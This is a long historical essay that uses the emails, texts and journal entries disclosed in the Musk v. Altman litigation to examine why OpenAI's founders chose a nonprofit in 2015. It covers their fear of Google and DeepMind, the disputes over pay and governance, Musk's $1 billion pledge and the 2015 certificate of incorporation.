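# Why OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit: the evidence of their 2015–2018 emails and messages

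## Who the founders were and how their messages became public

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, was founded in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, a charity with no shareholders. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm so that it could take money from investors. Elon Musk, a founder and the largest early donor, sued the company and two of his co-founders over that change in 2024, and lost because he had waited too long. During the case, both sides published emails, text messages and notes from 2015 to 2018 in which the founders argued about what sort of organisation to build. These documents are the best evidence available of why the founders started a charity when they could probably have raised venture capital.

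### The founders and their go-betweens

OpenAI (2025) named four founders in an October 2025 motion asking the judge to rule without a trial: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk. Altman and Musk were the co-chairs. Musk already ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, out of roughly $133 million in donations to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. He left the board in February 2018. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups, and became OpenAI's chief executive only in 2019.

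Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same job at OpenAI. Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, led the science. They ran the laboratory day to day and usually acted as a pair in the 2017 negotiations. Musk was often absent. In July 2016 he admitted to having "very little bandwidth to think about the company", in an email listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

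Because Musk was busy, much of the correspondence went through people who worked for him. The most important was Shivon Zilis. OpenAI describes her as a liaison between Musk and the lab. The Verge calls her Musk's chief of staff, a title it also gives to Sam Teller, who was mostly just copied on the emails. Zilis met the other founders and wrote to Musk about what they had said, and for some conversations her summary is the main written record. She was not neutral, however. In February 2018, as Musk was leaving, she texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". She later sat on OpenAI's board, and Fortune (2026) notes that she is the mother of four of Musk's children.

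Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, arranged the donations and the lease on OpenAI's building. In September 2017 he registered a for-profit company that Musk intended OpenAI to become.

### The three legal forms

The founders argued about three kinds of organisation, and they used the names loosely.

A nonprofit has no owners, and a board of directors controls it. The founders also call it a 501(c)(3), after the section of the US tax code that exempts it. Altman's plan of 20 November 2015 was for a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, which would elect two outsiders by majority vote. A nonprofit can pay salaries and take in more than it spends, but it cannot pay the surplus out to private persons. Musk understood this, writing that same month that any positive net revenue "would just flow to cash reserves".

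A C corp is an ordinary American company, owned by shareholders who elect its directors. Shareholders can receive its profits as dividends or sell their shares for more than they paid. Large investors often bargain for extra power over the board. In September 2017 Musk proposed that his own investment round carry the right to appoint four directors.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) also has shareholders, who elect the board and can take the profits, but its directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. The founders call this a "B-corp", and it was new to some of them. Musk had "never even heard of a B-corp until sam brought it up", according to notes of a September 2017 call printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Sutskever preferred the form to a C corp, which he thought was "in some sense" not beholden to the mission. But someone with most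 of the votes can control a PBC about as firmly as a C corp, which is why the founders could agree on the form in 2017 and still quarrel over who would run it.

The forms can also be combined. On 20 November 2015 Musk suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", and the 2019 arrangement put a company with limited investor returns under the nonprofit's control. So a founder who favours "keeping the nonprofit" may mean the whole organisation or only one piece of it. On the September 2017 call Musk clearly had only one piece in mind, since he wanted a new company, with the nonprofit continuing "in some form".

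### How the messages came out

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He alleged that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement and become, in effect, a closed subsidiary of Microsoft, its largest investor. The Decoder reported that, as evidence of what the founders had agreed, his lawyers cited an email Altman sent him in the summer of 2015 setting out the plan for the laboratory.

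OpenAI (2024) replied on 5 March with a blog post signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. They used a handful of emails to argue that Musk himself had accepted that OpenAI needed a for-profit entity to raise billions of dollars, and that he had agreed the "open" in the name did not oblige the laboratory to share all its science. VentureBeat described the emails as heavily redacted.

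Musk dropped the state suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing, and filed a new one in federal court in August. The larger release came that November, when his lawyers amended the complaint and emails from the founding years entered the court file as exhibits. The lawyers wanted to show that the others had won Musk's support by promising a nonprofit and had then broken that promise. The exhibits date back to 25 May 2015, when Altman asked Musk whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", a message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

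A month later, on 13 December, OpenAI (2024) published a second collection to argue, in the words of its headline, that "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". The company added text messages between Brockman and Zilis, and the registration record of the PBC that Birchall had created.

In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, sent the case to trial, and newly unsealed filings showed that Brockman had kept a journal. Nobody had known of it until then, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. Musk's lawyers quoted entries from November 2017 as evidence that Brockman and Sutskever had secretly wanted a for-profit while Musk believed otherwise. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes a statement from one of those lawyers, Marc Toberoff, about "knowingly false assurances".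 On 16 January OpenAI responded by publishing longer passages from the same notes, with the quoted words highlighted, to argue that Musk's side had taken them out of context.

The last and biggest batch of messages came out during the trial. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) limited the parties to documents on the exhibit list and generally let jurors see only those that the judge had admitted or both sides had accepted. The court began releasing exhibits on 29 April, and Brockman's journal entries followed in May. Musk's side was trying to prove fraud and the breach of a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for the purpose it was given for. OpenAI was trying to prove that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit and had wanted to run it. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so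 the verdict did not settle whose reading of the messages was right.

### How far the record can be trusted

Lawyers or a company under attack handled everything in these releases, and both sides left things out. In one filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the call notes, the sentence continues "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI's December 2024 post, in turn, includes the November 2015 email in which Musk preferred a C corp with a parallel nonprofit, but omits another from that month, later a trial exhibit, in which he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3". Either email alone would mislead a reader about how much Musk supported a nonprofit.

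It is somewhat reassuring that the two sides were opponents, because each had good reason to publish whatever the other had cut. By May 2026, each had had two years to do so. Material that helped neither side is more likely to be missing.

OpenAI hid some names in the emails it published. On 26 December 2018 Musk wrote to the other founders that humanity's future was "in the hands of" someone whose name OpenAI redacted. The trial exhibit shows that the name was "Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The exhibit also includes the replies, which OpenAI's post had omitted. The trial copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that Hassabis was also the outside correspondent in an exchange of 2 January 2016 about the dangers of open-source AI. These deletions matter because the founders' fear of DeepMind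 is one of the possible reasons they started OpenAI.

Other passages are still redacted. In OpenAI's copy of an email of 21 July 2017, Brockman sets out a path from nonprofit to for-profit to government project, and a long redacted block follows. In OpenAI's 2025 motion, a sentence about the early funding begins "Musk proposed", and the rest is redacted.

The surviving copies also differ in places. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email objecting to the control Musk would have over the new company. In the court copy, they write that they had been considering their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", a promise not to poach staff. In OpenAI's copy, the phrase is "(even the non-solicit agreement)". Nobody has explained the difference, but it does not seem to affect what the email shows about their motives.

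The times on the replies matter more. OpenAI's copy puts two replies from Musk and one from Altman all at 2:17 that afternoon, which looks like a copying error. In the court copy, Altman had a night to think before he wrote, at 9:17 the next morning, that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Press summaries need the same care. The Verge reports that OpenAI's founding certificate of December 2015 gave its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what human minds can do, benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's motion, that wording comes from an April 2020 amendment. The 2015 certificate mentioned funding research and said the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Anyone who relied on the later text would miss the commitment to openness in the founders' original certificate.

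Much of what the founders discussed was never written down. When Altman brought up money and governance in October 2015, Musk answered, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." In July 2017 Sutskever said his idea for securing exclusive access to new chips was "best to discuss on a call". In December 2018 Altman offered to talk about fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Some of the most colourful claims about the 2017 talks, such as Musk's wish to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, come from OpenAI's later account of what he said aloud.

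Most of the eleven people usually counted as OpenAI's founders were outside the inner group, and they also hardly appear in the record. Schulman and Zaremba put their names to the March 2024 post, but that was more than eight years after OpenAI was founded. Andrej Karpathy, a member of the founding research team, appears mainly after Musk hired him away to Tesla in June 2017. The evidence on whether the nonprofit form helped persuade researchers to join is largely what Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever believed about those researchers.

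A private message written before a decision is better evidence of motive than a public text, a negotiating position or a later recollection. Public texts are written to influence their readers. While drafting the launch announcement in December 2015, Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Negotiating positions can be even less reliable. On 20 September 2017, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever to go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", five days after Birchall had registered the for-profit company for him. Recollections are weaker evidence because every founder who testified in 2026 had a stake in how their motives were judged. Gonzalez Rogers remarked during the trial that the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported.

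The messages were private, but they may not have been candid. In October 2015 Altman was suggesting that Musk commit $100 million, so he had good reason to emphasize what worried Musk. Brockman's journal is probably the least guarded of the documents, but the entries that the two sides fought over in January 2026 date from November 2017, nearly two years after the founders chose a nonprofit.

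## The fear of Google and DeepMind, 2015–2016

Altman's first message to Musk about an AI laboratory was only a few sentences long, but it included both the fear of Google and the idea of a nonprofit. He sent it on the evening of 25 May 2015, more than six months before the founders announced OpenAI. Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

### Altman's argument of 25 May 2015

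Altman wrote that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", so he asked Musk whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought many of the fifty or so best researchers would join. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". The project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it.

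Altman gives arguments for very little of this. He does not explain why he thinks AI is unstoppable, though the view is plausible, since many companies and countries can do the research and a ban would have to bind them all. Even if nobody can prevent AI, governments or companies might still delay it, and Altman does not consider whether a delay would be worthwhile.

Altman also doesn't say what is wrong with Google, and he seems to have expected Musk to supply the reasons himself. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes the line about Google as a sign that Altman was worried about the company developing AGI, which is probably right. He also assumes that it matters a great deal who builds AGI first. It does if the first AGI gives its owner a lasting advantage, but it matters much less if rivals can copy it within months.

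The largest gap in Altman's argument is between "someone other than Google" and YC. A university, a government or another company would also have fit that description. The only reason he gives for his own project is that it could probably hire the right people.

Altman is definite about Google but describes the legal form only vaguely. He brings up the nonprofit at the end, as a way to settle who would own the technology. He does not suggest that a company would be more dangerous, and he wants to pay the staff roughly as a company would.

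### Google, DeepMind and Larry Page

In 2015 it was reasonable to think that Google might develop advanced AI first. Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI back then (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He was exaggerating, but Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also said in pre-trial testimony that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around that time.

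Much of that strength came from DeepMind, which Hassabis had co-founded in 2010 with the stated aim of building AGI. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese account drawn from a biography and a documentary about Hassabis, puts the price Google paid at $650 million. Other reports give figures as low as $400 million. Hassabis had grown tired of repeated fundraising, according to Huxiu, and the sale gave him Google's computing power while letting him keep running the laboratory independently.

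Musk had invested in DeepMind. Huxiu says he put in $5 million because he believed such an important tool should be in responsible hands, and partly because Hassabis had won him over by describing DeepMind as a Manhattan Project with himself as its Oppenheimer. By the time Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, Musk had already backed a company described to him as one, and Google had bought it.

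Musk gave a more personal explanation on the first day of his testimony, when he told the jury that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Page co-founded Google and was running it in 2015. A "specieist" here is someone who favours humans over digital life. In Musk's fuller account, reported in Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived.

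This account of Musk's quarrel with Page does not come from documents of the time. In their 2015 and 2016 emails released in 2024, the founders write repeatedly about Google, DeepMind and Hassabis but never mention the quarrel. The detailed accounts all date from years later, and most come from Musk. The New York Times places the argument at a party for Musk's birthday, where guests gathered to listen. In its account, Page expected humans to merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won. That position is stranger and less callous than the one Musk attributed to him in court.

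The date is uncertain too. Musk told the jury that the conversation was in 2015, but Walter Isaacson's biography of him puts it in 2013. Musk's birthday is at the end of June, so if the quarrel happened at his 2015 party, it came a month after Altman's email and cannot have prompted it.

It is also unclear how much the argument damaged the friendship. In 2016, Fortune still listed the two men among business leaders who were secretly best friends, according to *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*. In a September 2025 deposition, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said the friendship ended because he hired Sutskever, whom Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had all tried to keep at Google. The two accounts are compatible, since the insult may have turned Musk against Page and the hiring may have turned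 Page against Musk. But the quarrel is at best evidence of why Musk agreed to Altman's proposal, and it does not explain why Altman made it.

### Musk's messages of 2016

In February 2016, OpenAI was two months old, and DeepMind had just announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. On 19 February, Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind", by which he presumably meant AGI, rose every year. He thought it might not pass 50% within two to three years but would probably pass 10%, which did not sound crazy to him "given their resources".

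Musk meant the estimate more to hurry his colleagues than to forecast. In the next paragraph, he said he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and asked for a significant result from OpenAI within six to nine months. Sutskever's reply that morning, which OpenAI published in full, was calmer. He listed several unsolved problems, including learning without labelled examples and carrying knowledge from one task to another, and wrote that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He thought big clusters of computers helped but mattered less than the people who had the ideas. If he was right, DeepMind's resources were a weaker reason for alarm than Musk supposed.

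Two days later Brockman asked Musk how much OpenAI should offer new researchers. On 22 February Musk told him to pay whatever it took, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

In another 2016 email, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that DeepMind was playing in the Super Bowl while OpenAI was playing in the Puppy Bowl, a televised parody with puppies. He also described a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding as "extremely alarming". Both remarks appear in Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a copy of a Verge article.

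Of these messages, Musk's note of 27 April 2016 comes closest to a statement of purpose. A New York Times employee working with the columnist Maureen Dowd had asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". Musk sent his answer to Teller. He wrote that a powerful technology can do both good and harm, that caution was wise, and that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He ended, "That is why we created OpenAI."

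Musk wrote that last line as a reply to a newspaper, though lawyers and journalists can easily quote it as a private confession. The note is still useful because it matches what he was telling colleagues in private. He does not mention Google or OpenAI's nonprofit status in it.

### Carelessness, concentration and losing

The founders feared that Google might be careless about safety, that one firm or one man might end up with all the power, and that somebody other than themselves might build AGI. They seldom separated these three fears about Google.

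The fear that Google would be careless about safety has the least support in the messages of these two years, even though Musk put it at the centre of his testimony. In his emails he complains about DeepMind's speed, talent and philosophy, but hardly about its safety practices. Altman wrote to him in June 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement" at the new laboratory. He may have been implying that it was not one at Google, but he did not say so. Hassabis is also an odd target for the charge, since by January 2016 he was warning Musk about dangers in OpenAI's approach. Perhaps Musk trusted Hassabis on safety but distrusted Page, who was ultimately in charge of both Google and DeepMind. The evidence for this is largely Musk's memory of one conversation.

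There is much better evidence that the founders feared a concentration of power. In a November 2015 email described in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Musk proposed the name "Freemind" because it suggested the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The same complaint appears in the messages of 22 February and 27 April 2016, and in September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared Musk's worry about an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. The weakness is that nobody says what Hassabis had done to justify this fear. Musk's "one mind" could refer to a machine or a man. Brockman's testimony suggests the man, since he recalled Musk opening a dinner about AI by asking, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" But Brockman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and was recalling the dinner about a decade later.

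Fear of losing recurs in the messages of 2016. Musk's advice about competitors, his talk of getting "whipped" and his Puppy Bowl joke are all about OpenAI falling behind. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) goes further, saying that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in large part to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis. That fits the email of May 2015, but it does not settle their motive, because anyone who thought a Google victory would be a disaster would also want to win. It would tell us more if the founders had been unhappy at the thought of a careful, well-governed rival developing AGI first, but they do not discuss that possibility in these emails.

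PC Gamer quotes an undated note about racing "Demis" that contains the words "gotta get there first". It attributes the note to Altman, but that attribution is doubtful. The note's writer also says that Musk has "now given it to us", which suggests a date well after 2016.

### Whether a rival would make the race worse

If Google was likely to be careless, a new competitor might make it more so, because each laboratory would have to keep up with the other and would find it harder to defend safety work that delayed a product. Musk was at least aware that OpenAI could do harm. In April 2016, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early unit of a new supercomputer, he told him that OpenAI was a nonprofit for developing safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

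Hassabis made a related objection to Musk directly on 2 January 2016, in an email that Internal Tech Emails published with his name restored. He congratulated Musk on landing a rocket, then criticised the interviews in which the founders were praising open-source AI. He wrote that open-sourcing was no "panacea" for safety, and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He objected to giving the technology away, not to the existence of a second laboratory, and Sutskever partly agreed with him about giving it away. He did not address the charge that DeepMind wanted one mind to rule the world, which Musk put to Brockman and Altman seven weeks later.

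Some months afterwards, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff were uneasy too. They wanted to talk because they feared OpenAI would create a public narrative that any closed-source AI was wrong. Axios says Hassabis was more focused on using AI to cure diseases and make scientific discoveries. In August 2026 he stepped down as head of Google DeepMind to concentrate on his drug-discovery company. One would not expect that of someone who wanted to rule the world, but it proves little about his aims ten years earlier.

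The founders never answered the race objection in one place, but their messages contain parts of an answer. Altman argued first that if AI was coming anyway, staying out of the race would only leave it to Google. In November 2015 Brockman added that OpenAI should enter the field "as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". In March 2016, while running his answers for a Wired article past Musk, Brockman suggested that many AI agents of similar ability could keep a single bad actor in check, but admitted that OpenAI did not have all the answers.

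This is a reasonable reply to someone worried about concentration, since a second strong laboratory ends the first one's monopoly, but it doesn't address the risk of carelessness well. Even if AI is inevitable, how fast it should arrive is a separate question, and two laboratories in a hurry may leave less time for safety than one. Brockman's neutral group is also hard to reconcile with Musk's demands for urgency three months later.

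When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google responded by rushing out its own chatbot, Bard, and then merging its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis, as Huxiu recounts. The founders could not have known in 2015 that this would happen, and another company might have provoked the same response. But it is the kind of effect we would expect if the objection were right.

The founders later took some account of this problem. In a draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019, OpenAI said that to avoid "a competitive race" it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values. Zilis, who was close to the founders, had already considered slowing DeepMind down instead of outrunning it, and told Musk in February 2018 that slowing Hassabis was the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted that he could do it "in a meaningful way".

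### Whether the fears called for a nonprofit

A nonprofit was a handicap for someone who only wanted to beat Google, because competing required a lot of money and a nonprofit depended on donors for it.

The fear of carelessness gives a somewhat better reason, because investors may press a laboratory to release products before they are safe. Musk made this argument on the witness stand, saying that AI had to stay out of the hands of anyone trying to make money from it to keep it from "killing us all", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He later acknowledged that xAI, his own AI company, is a for-profit. But he never blames the profit motive in his 2016 messages about DeepMind.

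The best argument for a nonprofit is that it helps prevent concentration of power. DeepMind's shareholders sold it to Google, but a nonprofit has no shareholders who could sell it that way. Musk was an investor in DeepMind at the time of the sale, yet neither he nor Altman makes this argument in the emails. A nonprofit can still concentrate power if its board is very small, and Altman's June 2015 plan left the difficult decisions to five people.

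In court Musk linked the fear to the legal form. "What would be the opposite of Google?" he asked, and answered, "An open-source nonprofit." He made nearly the same argument in the "Freemind" email, where he also proposed an independent 501(c)(3), but the contrast he drew there was with AI that would be "freely available to all", which concerns access to the technology rather than ownership of the laboratory. That month he also wrote in favour of a C corp with a parallel nonprofit. By December 2016 his fear of DeepMind was making him doubt the choice of a nonprofit. DeepMind was "moving very fast", he wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move".

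## Choosing a nonprofit, June to December 2015

Altman sent Musk a proper plan a month after first suggesting "some sort of nonprofit", and revised it twice that autumn. Musk objected to the last version but proposed something similar within days. No memo comparing the legal forms has surfaced, so readers must infer the founders' reasons from short emails about pay, board seats and names.

### Altman's foundation, 24 June

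Altman's email of 24 June 2015, later Exhibit 5 at the trial, had five points. The laboratory would try to build general AI before anyone else did and use it to give individuals more power, which Altman thought was the safest way for the future to go. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five governors would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Microsoft's Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Somebody else would run the team, and that person "probably shouldn't be on the governance board", as The Verge quotes him.

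The foundation was meant to settle who owned the technology. In May Altman had written that it should belong to the world, but the world cannot hold patents or sign licences, so an organisation had to do so on its behalf. A foundation suited that role because it has no shareholders. In practice, though, five people would decide what was good for the world, and Altman suggested no way for anyone outside the group to overrule or replace them. The other four people he wanted in the group had all made fortunes in technology. He may have chosen them as much for their money as for their judgement, and by October he was asking at least two of them for donations.

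The pay scheme was more original. Researchers would get a competitive salary from the laboratory and shares in YC. Altman wanted their financial upside to be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict. He did not explain the conflict, but presumably he meant that a researcher who owns part of an AI laboratory gets richer when it releases a successful system, even one it should have held back. The value of YC's shares depended on hundreds of start-ups, so a researcher would lose little by arguing against a release. Some conflict remained, since some of those start-ups might have profited from the laboratory's technology, but the scheme was a serious attempt to address a problem that any AI company with stock options has.

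Musk replied that night, "Agree on all." This is weak evidence of what he thought, because he was also responding to Altman's question about how much time Musk would give and his discussion of a public letter on regulation. Musk did not object to a foundation, or to the pay scheme he would criticise five months later.

In July 2015 Musk had dinner with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, among others. According to counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against Musk that April, they mainly discussed whether a new laboratory could become and stay competitive with DeepMind. The filing does not mention any discussion of legal form. Altman and Brockman decided straight after the dinner to go ahead with the laboratory, and began recruiting.

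### The Safety Board, October

Altman's next surviving proposal, Exhibit 7, was mostly about money. He suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked whether he could give another $30 million over five years. He hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" and expected Zuckerberg to decline, because Facebook had its own AI lab.

In the same exchange he proposed a Safety Board. He and Musk would be its first two members, with perhaps three more joining over the next year. The board would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Both the board and whoever ran the laboratory would have to approve the release, so the people who had built a system could not release it on their own.

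The Safety Board had a narrower job than the one Altman had given his five governors in June. The governors were to work out what was good for the world, while the Safety Board only had to be able to say no, which is more realistic to ask of a small committee. This job did not require a nonprofit, since a company can write a safety veto into its charter. But shareholders who lose money because of the veto may be able to replace the people who hold it, and a nonprofit has no shareholders. That would have been a good argument for a nonprofit, but Altman did not make it.

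Musk answered that governance was critical, because he did not want to pay for a project that later went in "the wrong direction". A donor has more reason to worry about this than an investor, who can often sell their stake if they dislike where a company is going. So choosing a nonprofit, which took away Musk's prospect of a return, probably made him care more about having a say.

### Musk's objection of 20 November

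Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had made offers to their founding team by November. On 20 November, Altman sent Musk the plan for "YC AI, which will be a Delaware non-profit", with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

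The separate Safety Board was gone, and the ordinary board now held the veto. One of its three members, Sutskever, would lead the research, although in June Altman had wanted to keep the head of the team off the board. Altman and Musk could still outvote Sutskever, but leading the research and overseeing it were no longer fully separate roles. The number of outsiders had also fallen from three out of five, all named, to two whom the board would elect later.

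Musk replied within two hours, with concerns about independence and incentives rather than safety. He wanted the laboratory to be supported by YC but independent of it, and "not what sounds like a subsidiary". He also thought that paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He concluded, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit."

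Musk complained about the incentives in Altman's plan, under which a researcher would work for the laboratory but hold shares in YC. A great discovery by her would hardly change the value of those shares, but she would make a fortune if YC happened to back the next Airbnb, even though she had contributed nothing to it. Musk wanted people to work hard for the laboratory's success, and a C corp could give them shares in it.

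In June, Altman had presented pay that did not depend on what people built as an advantage, but Musk now called it a defect. Giving staff shares in the laboratory would discourage slack work but would not prevent premature releases, so which of them was right depends on which problem one fears more. Musk seems to have been thinking only about effort. He also did not explain what the parallel nonprofit would do. It might have owned the technology and controlled the company, or it might have given grants and had no power at all.

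OpenAI put this email first in its December 2024 collection as proof that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. He had questioned it, but his doubts on 20 November were about YC and pay. He had not mentioned capital, though the company's commentary moves directly to the need to attract it.

### The "pure play 501c3"

In Exhibit 12, Musk proposes to Altman an "independent, pure play 501c3", with a "crystal clear focus" on strong AI "distributed widely to humanity". The Verge dates the exchange only to November 2015. The exact day would show how long Musk preferred a C corp.

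Other emails narrow down the date of Exhibit 12. Musk begins that email by telling Altman about a "great call with Greg". At 6:11 pm on Sunday 22 November, Brockman wrote to Musk to follow up a phone call from earlier that day, and invited ideas for a new name. At 7:48 pm Musk told Brockman that staff should get a cash bonus by default, which they could turn into YC stock or perhaps SpaceX stock. In Exhibit 12 he describes much the same scheme to Altman and makes a first attempt at a name, "Freemind".

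Altman's answer also helps date Musk's proposal. According to Digital Today's summary of a Business Insider report, Altman thought "Freemind" was rather close to DeepMind and suggested "Axon" instead. The naming emails in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) show that Brockman told Musk on the afternoon of 23 November that he and Altman had thought of Axon "last night". Musk replied at 4:10 that it sounded too much like Exxon and that he was "going back and forth" on Freemind. It would have been odd for Altman to suggest Axon after that. Musk therefore almost certainly made his proposal on 22 November, or on the 23rd at the latest, two or three days after he had recommended a C corp.

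Musk probably changed his mind about nonprofits less than the two emails suggest when read side by side. The word "independent" dealt with his complaint about YC. The cash bonus dealt with most of his complaint about pay, although staff could still choose YC stock and the founding team did receive some. On this reading, he never objected much to a nonprofit itself. He disliked two details of Altman's version, suggested a C corp as a quick fix, and then found another fix. Brockman may also have persuaded him on the phone, since Musk came away "super impressed with everyone so far".

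The later email deserves more weight because it is longer and more considered, and because Musk committed himself personally in it. He offered whatever time would be useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla, because AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". He said he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement". Still, he switched from one legal form to the other over a weekend, which suggests that he did not hold either as a matter of deep principle.

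Altman offered the new organisation a shared building and the help of YC's lawyers, and came to accept the name Freemind before the founders dropped it. The nonprofit had been his idea, so he had little reason to debate it. OpenAI says in its counterclaims that Musk made independence from YC a condition of becoming more involved, and that the others agreed. It also says the founders were satisfied that a nonprofit alone would serve the mission "for the time being". OpenAI used that phrase in 2025, when it was defending its for-profit arm, and none of the surviving messages from these months describes the nonprofit as temporary.

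### The $1 billion pledge

Musk's email to Brockman at 7:48 on 22 November was mainly about a draft of the launch announcement. Brockman and Altman had planned to announce $100 million. Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and suggested a $1 billion funding commitment. He wrote "This is real" and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not give.

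Musk chose the figure of $1 billion for how it would sound. These emails contain no calculation of what an AI laboratory would need. His promise was more a guarantee than a gift, because he would owe the full amount only if nobody else gave anything. He eventually gave $38 million. OpenAI's lawyers leave out that the promise was conditional when they say that he "pledged $1 billion in donations".

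OpenAI's launch announcement names the donors as Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, YC's co-founder Jessica Livingston, Amazon's cloud business, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC's research arm. It doesn't name Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz, the donors Altman had hoped for in June.

The pledge probably did more than any argument about governance to lead the founders to a nonprofit. The usual reason to set up a company is that investors will put in far more than donors will. With Musk apparently backing a billion dollars, the founders did not have to weigh that reason in 2015, and none of them raised it. But the charity then depended on one man, as Sutskever seems to have noticed. On 21 November, the day before a dinner with Musk, he texted Brockman that "since he'll be bankrolling it it'll be hard to stop it", apparently about Musk's influence over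 the project.

### The certificate of 8 December

OpenAI, Inc. came into existence at 2:22 p.m. on 8 December 2015, when Delaware's Secretary of State received its certificate of incorporation. That morning, Musk and Altman had been exchanging drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs.

OpenAI attached a scan of the certificate to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's Attorney General. The office stamped the form on 28 August 2017, so the scan shows the original wording, before the April 2020 amendment. The certificate does not contain the word "safety".

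The 2015 text is much plainer. OpenAI was a nonprofit "organized exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes", and its specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to" AI. The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

The fifth article puts that last phrase into effect by dedicating the corporation's property "irrevocably" to the purposes above and forbidding any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI closed, whatever remained after it paid its debts would go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose. The sixth article rules out capital stock, so OpenAI, Inc. could never have shares to sell.

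The certificate's strong language shows what the founders bound themselves to do, but it is poor evidence of why they did it. Federal tax law requires a 501(c)(3) to commit its assets to exempt purposes and keep them from private insiders, and charities unrelated to AI have nearly identical clauses.

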